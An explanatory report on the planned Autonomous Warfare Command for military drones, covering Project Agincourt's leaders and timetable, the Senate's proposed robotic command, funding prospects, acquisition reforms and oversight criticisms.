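Space Command had an easier start than AUTOWARCOM will have. Strategic Command already had a space mission, officers who worked on it and operations centres that tracked satellites. Trump's memorandum could transfer all of that in one sentence because a single commander was responsible for it. No single headquarters runs the military's drones. Task Force Autonomous Warfare is the closest thing to a ready-made staff, but it does not command the services' drone units.

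In December 2019 Congress gave Space Command a matching service, the Space Force, which recruits and trains space specialists and buys most of the military's satellites. Trump had called for the Space Force in June 2018, but unlike Space Command, it required an act of Congress. The two now divide the work as other services and combatant commands do. AUTOWARCOM has no matching service, so its pilots, mechanics and drones would come from services that also want them for their own units. Hegseth's "service-like authorities" are an attempt to make up for that.

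The two commands differ most in how their responsibilities are defined. Space Command's area has a fixed lower boundary, so it is usually clear whether an operation falls within it, whereas drones can be anywhere. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, the think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, told the magazine that many drones and robots will become part of an individual soldier's equipment, and he doubted that a central command suits them.

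An infantry squad uses a quadcopter much as it uses binoculars or a mortar, and the squad's commander needs all three to work together. A headquarters responsible for the quadcopter but not the mortar could improve the supply of drones without knowing much about the attacks they support. This is less of a problem for long-range attack drones, which a central headquarters could buy, store and send to whichever region needs them.

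Cyber Command is a closer precedent in this respect because it became a full combatant command in 2018 and still has no matching service. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force train and supply its teams. Some officers and members of Congress have long complained that the services do this unevenly and that people with scarce skills rotate out too soon. They usually propose a separate Cyber Force as the remedy. AUTOWARCOM could face the same complaints, but a separate drone service would be hard to design because every other service would still need its own drones.

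### What Congress has drafted

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star drone command more than three months before Hegseth did. On 11 June it approved its defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9. Section 917 would allow the creation of a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM), the proposal DefenseScoop had described.

The committee had debated for years how to centralise drone operations, a staff member told Breaking Defense (2026). Ukraine, which has made its drone forces a separate branch of the military, was one inspiration, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). The senators chose a different model, since a combatant command relies on other services for its people.

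The bill would allow the president to create the command but would not require it. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) says the president "may establish" RASCOM under section 161, and the Senate Armed Services Committee writes of "permitting" the command. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator who voted against the bill as a whole, also called the provision permissive, Novelly reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* likewise describes the command as an option for the Pentagon, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the committee recommended that the Senate "mandate" it.

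The choice of verb was deliberate. The six sections just before the RASCOM provision state that the president "shall" establish the regional commands for Africa, the Middle East, Europe, North America, Latin America and the Indo-Pacific. Those sections would stop a president from abolishing or merging these commands without a change in the law, whereas a president who created RASCOM would be free to close it.

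Section 917 would require the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, but not the Space Force, each to set up a component command with its own career paths, promotion tracks and training for drone specialists. RASCOM would get limited powers to buy equipment and a separate category in the defence budget, so that Congress could see what the whole effort costs. Its commander would become the main authority on operational testing of robotic and autonomous systems, but would have no responsibility for space systems, autonomous cyber weapons, nuclear command networks or the sensors used in air and missile defence.

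The bill also specifies whether the command would control how drone units fight, which Hegseth has left open. RASCOM could not direct operations in another command's area unless that command's leader handed over control or the defense secretary ordered it. It would pay for a subordinate headquarters in each region, which the regional commander would direct in operations. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the committee, writes in *Wicker Helping Military Embrace 21st Century Warfare* that RASCOM is not meant to be a standalone fighting force and would mainly support the regional commands.

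If the Indo-Pacific commander wanted to send drones against an enemy fleet, for example, RASCOM would have trained the crews, written the tactics and made sure Army and Navy drones could share data. The commander would decide when and where to launch the drones. Most descriptions of AUTOWARCOM suggest a similar preparatory role.

The committee and Hegseth may disagree about how long the arrangement should last. The staff member who spoke to Breaking Defense expected the command to "transition the force generation of unmanned systems to services sometime in the future". Force generation means recruiting, training and equipping units, so on this view RASCOM would get the services started and then return much of that work to them. Hegseth wants a permanent command. Section 917 sets no end date, so the staff member's expectation would not bind the Pentagon.

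The bill also would not give Hegseth everything he promised. Careers would remain with the services' component commands, and the command would have only the buying powers that the defense secretary chose to delegate. The powers in section 917 apply only if the president establishes RASCOM under that section. Trump could create AUTOWARCOM under section 161 alone, but it would not automatically receive those powers. To get them, he would have to use section 917 and accept its limits on control of operations, or persuade Congress to rewrite it.

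The proposal has opponents outside Congress. In July the Air & Space Forces Association, a non-profit that advocates for the Air Force and Space Force, wrote to Wicker and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat. In its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), the association praises other parts of the bill but warns that section 917 would "greatly complicate" drone development.

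Committee approval is only an early stage for a defence bill. The House version requires the Pentagon to update its policies on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions to reach that text. Congress had not enacted section 917 by early December.

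### The money

Section 917 would not fund the command even if it became law, because an authorization act sets policy and recommends spending levels, while a separate appropriations act provides the money. According to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, the Pentagon had hoped to fund AUTOWARCOM's start through a reconciliation bill whose passage was already in doubt in October. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures by a simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate.

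Those doubts grew in November, when Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for defence spending, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Coons expected total defence spending to be closer to $1 trillion. Fiscal 2027 had begun on 1 October, but Congress had still not settled the year's appropriations.

Senate appropriators have tried to save some of the money. Their bill provides nearly $1.1 trillion and moves almost $69 billion of the administration's requested one-time mandatory spending into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The bill also provides $9.4 billion in regular funding for the Golden Dome missile-defence project, to replace mandatory money the administration had sought. The committee lists drones and counter-drone technology among its priorities. AUTOWARCOM's start-up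 funds would also need to move into the regular budget, or the Pentagon would have to take money from existing programmes.

AUTOWARCOM may need only a modest sum in fiscal 2027, because that year's funding has to cover just the preparations. Its first full year of operations will depend on a budget that Congress takes up in 2027. If that budget is late and Congress passes stopgap funding in October 2027, the command would open under restrictions that generally keep spending at the previous year's level and bar the Pentagon from starting new programmes.

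Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so if section 917 is not law by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The new Senate will probably vote on the first commander, because the Pentagon does not plan to give Trump a name until early January.

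## Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command

Project Agincourt is a temporary Pentagon team that has one year, from October 2026 to October 2027, to design AUTOWARCOM and hand it over to a four-star commander. The team works out what the command will do, which powers it needs and how the services will supply it with trained people. Its leaders, Owen West and Senior Chief Max Strasiser, report directly to Hegseth.

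Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army in old-fashioned armour. He expects cheap drones to beat expensive weapons in a similar way. Vincent pointed out that Hegseth did not mention France's eventual victory in the Hundred Years' War, in about 1453.

### The founding memorandum

Hegseth set out the project in a memorandum of 30 September 2026, *Project Agincourt: Pathway to the Autonomous Warfare Command*. According to Vincent, he gave West three tasks: running the existing portfolio office for unmanned systems, testing a new way of buying drones (which Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition"), and setting up the command. Hegseth also told the team to work directly with Congress and the Joint Staff, the officers who support the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

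Project Agincourt and the portfolio office are easy to confuse because they have the same leaders. Hegseth said West and Strasiser would run the portfolio office "under a unique CEO-COO partnership", according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarises a report by The Intercept. They hold the same titles, chief executive and chief operating officer, at Project Agincourt. The portfolio office manages purchases and has no announced end date, while the project is due to finish when the command opens.

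West's formal power over the services' drone programmes comes from the portfolio office, and Hegseth has announced no comparable power for Project Agincourt. If the Navy's leaders disliked the team's design for their component command, for example, West would probably have to ask Hegseth to overrule them. The project therefore depends heavily on Hegseth's attention and his staying in office.

According to Vincent, Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that the portfolio office's work "must yield a repeatable procurement system" whose output is "the ability to adapt in combat" rather than any particular drone. That aim, like Replicator's second one, is hard for outsiders to check. The measure in West and Strasiser's October open letter is how quickly a working fix arrives, which will mean little unless the Pentagon also publishes how long fixes take now.

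Two former officials told The Intercept that the Agincourt arrangement was likely to lead to contracting fraud and failed technology, according to Bot Mutiny. They made these predictions in the project's first days, before it had a record to examine. But the arrangement gives West an obvious interest in finding that its new purchasing method works, because he is running the purchases, testing the method and designing the command that may inherit it. A fair verdict would have to come from somebody outside the project, such as the Government Accountability Office.

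### Owen West and Max Strasiser

West is a Marine Corps veteran who later traded energy at Goldman Sachs. Breaking Defense reported that he was the assistant secretary of defense for special operations from 2017 to 2019. That office supervises how Special Operations Command organises, trains and equips its forces, a role close to that of a service secretary. West therefore already knows the one combatant command with substantial service-like powers.

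West later worked at the Pentagon on the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, and took over the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in March 2026. When Hegseth gave him Project Agincourt about seven months later, he took a leave of absence from DIU so he could return once the command opens.

Travis Metz, West's deputy, became DIU's acting director. Metz spent 25 years in venture capital and private equity, worked with West on the cost-cutting initiative, and has run Drone Dominance, the Pentagon's programme for buying small drones in bulk. According to Breaking Defense, the law requires DIU to report directly to the defense secretary, so West has no formal authority over it while he is away. But he can probably get its help easily, because his former deputy leads it and it still has the three drone-related portfolios he chose.

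Strasiser is a Navy SEAL and test pilot. He is a senior chief petty officer, the Navy's second-highest enlisted rank. According to Vincent, he led the development of uncrewed boats, aircraft and containerised systems at Naval Special Warfare Development Group, better known as SEAL Team Six.

Enlisted personnel rarely help lead a Pentagon project of this size. Strasiser and West jointly sent the project's November memo to recipients who included the combatant commanders, all four-star officers. Neither man is in those officers' chain of command, and both rely on Hegseth's backing. Strasiser's appointment fits Hegseth's argument that people who have used drones should decide how the military develops them. But his old unit is small and highly selective, and an infantry division that has to train new drone pilots every year faces different problems.

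Vincent reported that Hegseth made West responsible for "strategic risk, resources, and scale" and Strasiser responsible for "operational problem-solving and the realities of employment in combat". If a drone boat's engine failed in rough water, Strasiser would presumably work with the crews on a repair. West would decide whether the repaired boat was worth buying in quantity and where to find the money.

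Few other members of the team are publicly known. Bonnie Evangelista, who leads buying for the portfolio office, helped found Tradewinds, an online marketplace where the Pentagon finds commercial artificial intelligence and data products. She came from the special operations office that West used to run. When Vincent asked in early October which posts on the team were filled, Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately answer.

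All three have a background in special operations. That experience is useful for designing a headquarters with its own buying powers, but Special Operations Command equips a relatively small force with specialised gear. AUTOWARCOM is supposed to spread cheap drones through the whole military, so it will have to handle ordinary units' much larger demand for training and spare parts.

### The approved mission

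In a one-page memo of 30 November 2026, West and Strasiser announced that the command's mission had official approval. The command is to take charge of autonomous warfare within the Pentagon and bring the services and companies together, so that the military can quickly field affordable uncrewed systems, expand their numbers and keep them working. It is also to "operationalize adaptation and deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", as quoted by Vincent.

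Most of this is the work of a military service or a buying office. The jargon "operationalize adaptation" presumably means routinely using lessons from combat to change equipment and tactics.

The phrase "deliver persistent combat power" could mean that the command will send its own drone units into battle, or that it will supply trained units for regional commanders to use. The Senate committee's bill favours the second role, but the approved wording lets Hegseth put off the choice.

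The statement sets no target for the number of drones, their readiness or their price, so observers could disagree about whether the command was succeeding. Winning the cost exchange is the closest to a measurable goal, but the result depends on which costs the Pentagon counts. For example, the cost of using a $2,000 drone to destroy a $2 million vehicle is higher if it includes the pilot's training and the drones that missed.

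The approval is not necessarily final either, because Trump could change the wording when he establishes the command.

### The calendar to October 2027

The November memo also sets four dates.

| Deadline | Task | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send implementation guidance to the joint force and direct the services on careers in robotics | No public confirmation |
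| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on buying powers and service-like authorities | Not yet due |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the commander | Not yet due; post empty |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability | Not yet due |

The first deadline fell four days after West and Strasiser issued the memo. By 5 December neither the Pentagon nor the press had confirmed that the guidance went out on time. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the Pentagon often keeps such documents internal. The November memo became public only because Vincent obtained it.

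The services already had some direction on careers. Demarest (2026) reports in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* that Hegseth announced new job frameworks at Quantico, and that the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered wider use of two existing specialties the next day. But the services also need to know how many people the command wants and what it expects their component commands to do. The Pentagon settles most of its budget figures around December, and administrations normally send their request to Congress early in the year. If detailed guidance arrives in January, the services may struggle to include the cost in their requests for fiscal 2028, when the command is due to open.

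The end-of-year date for conferring with Congress is also awkward, because changing the law requires a bill. The usual one is the annual defence authorization act, which Congress has generally finished in December in recent years. If this year's act leaves out the powers that Hegseth wants, the next one will probably not become law until after AUTOWARCOM opens. The team could try to add them to another bill, but members of Congress would have to agree to put the command ahead of many other proposals competing for inclusion.

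According to Vincent, the January date is when the Pentagon is due to send Trump its choice of commander. Trump would then have to accept the choice and send it to the Senate. The Senate confirmed Space Command's first commander about six months after Trump ordered that command to be created. If confirming AUTOWARCOM's commander took six months from 7 January, it would happen in early July 2027, less than three months before the command is due to be working. Hegseth told an audience at Quantico that a commander would come "soon" and "prepare the way", which suggests the commander would have a larger part in the preparations than that timetable would allow.

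Appointing the four-star commander early would also create a problem, because the commander would have strong views about the headquarters while West and Strasiser were still in charge of designing it. Hegseth has not explained who would decide if they disagreed over, for example, the size of the staff.

The goal for 1 October 2027 seems to have become more ambitious since the announcement. In September the Pentagon aimed to establish the command by that date. In the November memo, West and Strasiser promise initial operational capability by then. They will therefore have to open the new headquarters well before October, unless they settle for a very narrow first task.

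Vincent's list of milestones has nothing between 7 January and 1 October. It gives no dates for the steps that would turn the plan into an organisation: the president's order establishing the command, the choice of a headquarters site and the assignment of the first units. The team may have set those dates elsewhere.

The inventory of service programmes that West must produce as portfolio manager is probably also due around 29 December. He therefore has to finish it, consult Congress on the command's powers and help recommend its commander within about ten days over the holidays.

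### If Congress passes no law

If Congress does not pass legislation, West and Strasiser's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

Using those powers, he could give the commander much of West's current control over drone programmes, assign units to the command and order the services to follow its training standards. He could also tell the services to keep drone specialists in their jobs for longer. A headquarters with that authority could do much of what Hegseth described at Quantico, especially if the service secretaries cooperated.

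Delegation would not bypass Congress's control of the money, and it could not give the command its own workforce. Congress sets the size of each service, so every soldier who joined AUTOWARCOM would still count toward the Army's total.

The limits are clearest in officers' careers. Suppose an Army captain spends six years with drone units and becomes one of the military's best swarm tacticians. Hegseth could order the Army to keep her there, but her promotion to major would still depend on an Army board, which might prefer officers with more conventional careers. If officers concluded that drone work hurt their chances of promotion, many of the best would avoid it.

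Because Hegseth's successor could withdraw the delegated powers, a service might also comply slowly and wait for the next secretary, particularly if compliance meant giving up people or money.

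## The command's powers to buy weapons

Hegseth has promised AUTOWARCOM "acquisition authorities", meaning powers to develop and buy equipment, but he has not said what it may buy, at what price or under whose supervision. He wants the people who use drones to decide how to change them and to have money readily available for the changes. Project Agincourt is testing this approach under powers that West already holds as portfolio manager.

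### How the Pentagon normally buys a weapon

If the Army wants a new attack drone that a platoon can carry, its staff first writes a requirement that sets the drone's range, weight, warhead and other features. Until 2025, many such requirements then went to the Joint Staff for review under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A council of senior officers checked that each requirement met a real need and that the drone or other equipment would work with the other services' equipment. The target for the review was 103 days, but the GAO found in 2021 that the Joint Staff's data were too unreliable to show how often reviews met it.

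Next the Army needs a line in the budget. The Army starts planning each budget about two years before the money arrives, and the request passes through the defense secretary's office and the White House before Congress votes on it. An officer who discovers a need in January 2027 has probably missed the fiscal 2028 request and may have to wait until October 2028 for the money.

Congress often makes the wait longer by passing stopgap funding instead of a full budget. This delays the start of new programmes by five to seven months, according to a newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal 2025 was the first time the military spent an entire year under stopgap funding.

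Once the money arrives, a contracting officer invites companies to bid. Only contracting officers can legally commit the government to a purchase. The law normally requires competition, and a losing company can protest to the GAO, which has 100 days to decide. On larger programmes, a senior official called the milestone decision authority must also approve each move from one phase to the next, such as from development to production.

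The drone then goes through two kinds of test. Developmental testing checks whether it meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions, with bad weather, jamming and tired crews. Congress created an independent test office in 1983 because the services had an incentive to pass their own programmes. The office reports to Congress on the largest programmes before full production begins. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous staff.

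Finally, the Army issues the drone to its units, along with trained operators, manuals and spare parts.

| Step | Who usually decides | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The service, and the Joint Staff for some proposals until 2025 | Months to more than two years |
| Budget | The service, defense secretary and president propose; Congress decides | About two years |
| Contract | Contracting officer; milestone decision authority on larger programmes | Several months to more than a year |
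| Development and testing | Programme office and the service's testers; independent test office for the largest programmes | Months for a modified commercial drone, many years for an aircraft |
| Fielding | The service | Months for the first units, years for all of them |

The steps overlap, so the total is shorter than the sum of the rows. The GAO calculated in June 2025 that major programmes that had not yet delivered anything were expected to take an average of almost 12 years from formal start to first usable equipment. Those programmes are mostly for ships, aircraft and missiles, while a unit with money available can buy a commercial quadcopter in weeks.

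Existing law also gives the Pentagon faster ways to buy. The middle tier of acquisition is for prototypes and equipment that the Pentagon can field within five years. An "other transaction" agreement exempts a purchase from most procurement rules and is popular with technology companies that have never held a defence contract. The Space Development Agency, which buys satellites in batches, plans the budget for future batches before it fully knows their requirements, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's newsletter. It consults Congress closely as it does so.

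The Space Development Agency is the closest large precedent for the continual revision Hegseth wants, and it put satellites into orbit quickly. But the GAO found in early 2025 that the agency was committing to later batches before it had shown that the laser links on earlier ones worked as planned. Buying in short cycles saves money only if the results of one cycle are known in time to change the next order.

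### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Hegseth began overhauling this system well before he announced the command. In a one-hour speech at the National War College in November 2025, he said "speed" more than 25 times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*.

The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memo dated 7 November, abolished JCIDS. Each service now approves its own requirements. The Joint Staff reviews only those the law requires it to review, and must decide within 15 days. The oversight council now ranks the military's most pressing shared problems once a year.

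A board led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs picks from that list and recommends funding for solutions. The money comes from a reserve that the Pentagon sets aside in each budget, starting with fiscal 2027. The reserve is for what defense buyers call the "valley of death", the period when a prototype has been shown to work but no service has budgeted to buy it.

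Under these changes, the process starts from a problem instead of a specification, as Hegseth wants the new command to do. But the ranking is annual and the board sits in Washington, so the process is better suited to problems like defending Pacific bases against missiles than to fixing a faulty drone radio. The Joint Staff still takes urgent requests directly from the combatant commands.

The reform could also make AUTOWARCOM's work harder. If the Army and the Marine Corps set separate requirements for a small attack drone, each may choose batteries, radios and warheads that the other cannot use. West, as portfolio manager, can impose common standards, but the new commander would need a similar power, or at least West's cooperation.

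The Pentagon has been loosening its contracting rules too. Since 1 February 2026, it has operated under 31 blanket exceptions to the usual regulations (Naval Postgraduate School, 2026). In its *Open Letter to DIB on RFO*, the Department of War asked the defence industry for suggestions before rewriting every part of its own procurement rules. It later asked contractors how to streamline data and audit requirements for the business systems they use for tasks such as accounting and purchasing, according to the Defense Contract Management Agency. By August, the department had also asked Congress for new contracting powers, according to Shephard's *US Pentagon pushes for major reform of defence acquisition system*.

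AUTOWARCOM would therefore open under looser buying rules than any earlier command. Much of the old process is already gone, which weakens the argument that drone buyers need a four-star headquarters to escape it. The two-year budget cycle remains, and only Congress can change how it appropriates money.

### Warfighting acquisition

Vincent reported that Hegseth calls his alternative "warfighting acquisition", not the kind "that happens at the Pentagon". A unit describes a problem, and its operators work on a solution with engineers and company staff, using money held close to the unit. Troops then try out the product, and the engineers revise it based on the results.

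An infantry company in the Persian Gulf might find that its drones lose video whenever its own jammer is running. In the normal system, the company would report the fault, and the office that manages the drone would decide whether it was serious enough to fix. That office might then have to find money, change a contract and arrange tests. Under Hegseth's model, an engineer would work with the company's pilots, try other radio frequencies and buy 20 modified radios. The pilots would fly with them for a week, and the engineer would correct whatever still failed.

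Even if the radios work, buying 20,000 of them takes a larger contract, a factory with enough parts, and money that Congress has approved for the purpose. The model is therefore likely to save more time on the first 20 radios than on the rest.

West's powers as portfolio manager are strongest at this later stage. Under the June memo from the Department of War, he decides when a system is ready for mass production. He can choose which contracting office handles a purchase, act as that office's head if necessary, and shift money between drone programmes during the year within the usual limits. He can also nominate a programme for the government's highest priority rating, which requires suppliers to fill its orders first. Within 120 days of appointment, the manager must submit a plan that includes criteria for moving into production. If that period began with West's appointment, the plan is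 due in late January 2027.

Hegseth has promised to move "decisions and dollars" closer to combat units, but a contracting officer still has to approve most purchases, and federal law forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The Pentagon could post contracting officers to the units or give commanders a small allowance, but it has not announced which it prefers.

In a July 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones themselves, and reclassified the smallest models as consumable supplies, closer to ammunition than to aircraft. That removed paperwork, but a colonel who buys a drone for one brigade doesn't have to share what the brigade learns. AUTOWARCOM could help most by noticing when four units' drones have the same fault and paying once to fix it.

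In their October letter, West and Strasiser say they measure success by how fast a problem "receives a fielded, scalable solution" rather than by "paperwork milestones" such as the date an official approves a document, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*. They also cautioned that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

The delay is a better measure than Replicator's count of drones, which could include drones that no longer work against current jammers. The delay also matters to troops, few of whom care when the Pentagon signs a document.

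The measure still needs a precise definition. The clock could start when a pilot first notices the fault or when an office in Washington accepts the report, and those dates may be months apart. "Scalable" is weaker than "scaled", because 20 hand-built radios could count as a success if a factory could make more. An office that counts only the problems it solves will look faster if it drops the hard ones. A fair version would include the typical time, the share of problems still open after a set period, and how often fixes later failed.

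### Special Operations Command

Special Operations Command is the main model for the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth promises. Congress ordered its creation in 1986, partly because of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. Special operations units had belonged to services that often put other needs first, so Congress gave the new command its own buying powers in section 167 of Title 10.

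Under that section, the commander approves requirements for special operations forces, proposes their budget and controls how the command spends the money. A separate category in the defence budget, Major Force Program 11, keeps this money separate from the services' funds. The command has its own acquisition executive, who supervises purchases and negotiates with the services when they buy on its behalf. The law also requires an inspector general on the commander's staff to audit the command's contracts.

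The command may develop and buy only "special operations-peculiar" equipment and services, meaning those that ordinary forces do not need. The military services are responsible for supplying ordinary rifles, trucks and transport planes. For instance, the Air Force pays for a standard C-130 transport plane, and Special Operations Command pays for the guns and sensors that turn it into a gunship.

Auditors have found that the model works best for small purchases. In 2007 the GAO reviewed the programmes the command had undertaken since 2001, most of which were small and modified existing equipment. About 60 per cent had kept to their original cost and schedule. The others, which accounted for about half of the money, tended to be larger and more complex or to depend on a service to manage them. One was a miniature submarine for Navy SEALs. The command had planned to buy six, received one late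 and far over budget, and lost it after a fire in 2008.

In December 2023, the GAO criticised the command's more recent decision to buy 75 light attack aircraft, propeller planes derived from a crop duster, before finishing the analysis to justify that number. The command's buying powers had let it move quickly but did not require it to study the need first.

AUTOWARCOM's drones are closer to the small, quick purchases that Special Operations Command handles well. But Special Operations Command buys equipment "peculiar" to special operations. It can leave ordinary equipment to the services because its forces are a small minority, whereas Hegseth wants drones to become ordinary equipment for everyone. AUTOWARCOM would therefore buy very little if it were limited to drones that other units do not use, but it would compete with every service if it could buy any drone. Congress could instead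 divide the purchases by size or purpose, for example by giving the command long-range attack drones and leaving quadcopters to the Army and Marine Corps.

The sums are also much larger than at Special Operations Command, which has spent roughly $3 billion a year developing and buying equipment. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for the drone group DAWG alone, according to Inside Government Contracts.

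### Cyber Command

Cyber Command acquired similar powers much more slowly. Congress first allowed it to buy equipment in a 2015 law, when it was still a sub-unified command inside Strategic Command. It could buy only goods and services "peculiar" to cyber operations and spend up to $75 million a year, with an acquisition staff of ten. Section 167b, which Congress added in 2016, made it a full combatant command and gave its commander a role in requirements and budgets modelled on section 167.

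In a 2021 law, Congress gave the commander of Cyber Command control over planning and spending the money that trains and equips the main cyber force. This control took effect in fiscal 2024 and covered more than $2 billion a year. The services still pay their cyber troops' salaries and run their own ordinary computer networks, and Cyber Command has no authority to buy those networks for them.

In the meantime, Cyber Command depended on the services for many of its larger systems. For example, the Air Force managed a cyber data platform and the Army managed a training system. In November 2020 the GAO found that Cyber Command had not defined how these systems should work together or who should make decisions about them as a whole. A drone command that relied on several services' buying offices could have the same problem, although West's power to set technical standards should help.

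Congress took more than eight years to move Cyber Command from a $75 million allowance to real control of its budget. That gave Congress time to see how the staff managed a small sum before trusting them with more. Hegseth is asking for authority over people, money and purchases all at once, for a command that will open with no record of buying anything.

### The objection about waste and oversight

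Turse argues in The Intercept that Hegseth designed the command's purchasing powers "to thwart effective oversight". A former Pentagon official, whom Turse does not name because of the man's current job, told him to "expect a fiasco financially". Another former official instead expected resistance and inertia inside the Pentagon to obstruct the plan and leave money unspent.

Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, made the most specific criticism. In a statement reproduced in Bot Mutiny, he accuses Hegseth of wanting to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need" by using untested weapons in combat, and says Hegseth has admitted that this is his purpose. Murphy expects this approach to waste money and endanger American troops and their missions.

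Murphy's claim that Hegseth meant to remove oversight is an interpretation, and it goes too far. Hegseth spoke of faster adaptation and of testing on battlefields whenever feasible. "Testing on battlefields" could mean sending a drone to a combat unit after it has passed trials at home, to see how well it works under real jamming. It could also mean that combat is the drone's first serious trial. Hegseth has not ruled out the second meaning, so Murphy's concern about safety is reasonable.

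Turse's concern about money is also reasonable. If Congress approves the full request, DAWG's successor will have about 240 times what DAWG had to spend a year earlier. Even an honest and capable office would struggle to hire enough engineers, contracting officers and auditors to spend the money well. Turse also objects to defence contractors' role in planning Hegseth's wider reforms.

The Pentagon bases its case on the harm caused by delay. The Senate Appropriations Committee partly shares Hegseth's view that the department buys too slowly. It criticises the "lagging pace of acquisitions" and the slow use of lessons from recent wars, but warns that one-time funding will not fix these problems.

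The Iraq war provides a well-known example of the harm delay can do. In February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing many American troops, Marines in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 heavily armoured vehicles known as MRAPs. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Marine Corps officials had stopped processing the request. Large deliveries began only in 2007, after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles his top priority. The Marines had used a channel meant for urgent needs, but it failed because nobody with enough power was pushing their request.

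The rest of the MRAP story is less helpful to Hegseth, because once Gates intervened, the Pentagon bought thousands of vehicles quickly without a new combatant command. It gave contracts to nine companies and tested their vehicles in stages as production began. A determined defense secretary could therefore get speed and competition from the existing system, at least for one urgent item that Congress was eager to fund.

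### What combat can test

The low price of drones makes them cheaper to test. A standard statistical rule is that if a machine completes *n* independent trials without failing, its true failure rate is below 3/*n*, with about 95 per cent confidence. A hundred flights without a failure therefore suggest a rate below 3 per cent. If one-way drones cost a hypothetical $2,000 each, those flights would use up $200,000 of equipment. A hundred shots with a $3 million missile would cost $300 million.

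But this is an argument for thorough testing at home as much as for testing in combat. If the Pentagon can afford to crash a hundred drones, it can crash them on a range, where a warhead that goes off early is less likely to kill anyone. The drone's price also has little to do with the damage it can cause. A $2,000 drone that strikes the wrong vehicle kills the people inside just as a missile would, and an attack that depends on faulty drones may fail.

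Combat is more useful for finding out what the enemy will do. Testers can imitate a jammer they know about but not one that an opponent introduced last week, and a company's test pilots don't make the mistakes that soldiers make when they haven't slept. It makes sense to prove basic safety and reliability before deploying a drone, and then to learn in the field how well it works against a particular enemy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets additional requirements for weapons that pick their own targets.

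Strasiser brings relevant experience to the team as the first enlisted SEAL to graduate from the Navy's test pilot school, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*. The same release credits Drone Dominance, the bulk-buying programme, with delivering thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran. The team can learn from these systems if the units using them record what went wrong and pass it on.

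### Safeguards in the published documents

The June memo is the fullest published account of how West may buy drones. Under that memo and the November 2025 memo on requirements, the main safeguards are as follows.

| Safeguard | Position in the two memos |
|---|---|
| Joint review of requirements | Mostly dropped; remains where the law demands it |
| Operational testing | Kept, under the portfolio manager; independent test office unmentioned |
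| Safety certification | Kept; the manager may revise the standards |
| Power to stop a system from reaching troops | Kept; the manager holds it |
| Competition between companies | No explicit duty for the drone portfolio |
| Independent cost estimates | Unmentioned for the drone portfolio |
| Reporting to Congress | No new reports; the manager leads contacts with Congress on the programmes |

Safeguards the memo does not mention may still apply, because a memo cannot repeal a law. For example, if a drone programme is large enough to need an independent test report, West cannot waive that requirement. But many programmes for cheap drones may be too small to need one, and then the manager's own testing arrangements will matter most.

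Those arrangements give West two jobs that can conflict. Under the memo from the Department of War, the manager oversees operational testing and decides when to start mass production. West has publicly promised to be fast, so a bad test result would count against him by his own standard. The Senate's proposed drone command would have a similar weakness, because its commander would be the main authority on operational testing and could also receive buying powers. An independent tester inside the project could work just as quickly without a stake in the result.

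The memo tells buyers to use three routes: the ordinary federal rules, "other transaction" agreements and a simplified way of inviting commercial proposals. The ordinary rules require competition, with exceptions. Under an "other transaction" agreement, a company that won a competition to build a prototype can receive the production contract without competing again. That saves months, but it could also let a company whose engineers happened to be working beside the right unit win a very large order with little further competition.

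The Pentagon's recent purchases show that it can move quickly and still keep several suppliers. The Department of War made agreements with three companies, Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5, to complete testing and qualification of a new family of cheap cruise missiles. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in a press release that such agreements commit companies to deliver on time and on cost, and to invest in research and factories. Task Force 401 runs an online marketplace where several makers of counter-drone equipment list their products side by side. An officer in charge told the newsletter *Headlines* that the marketplace offers buyers "validated technologies".

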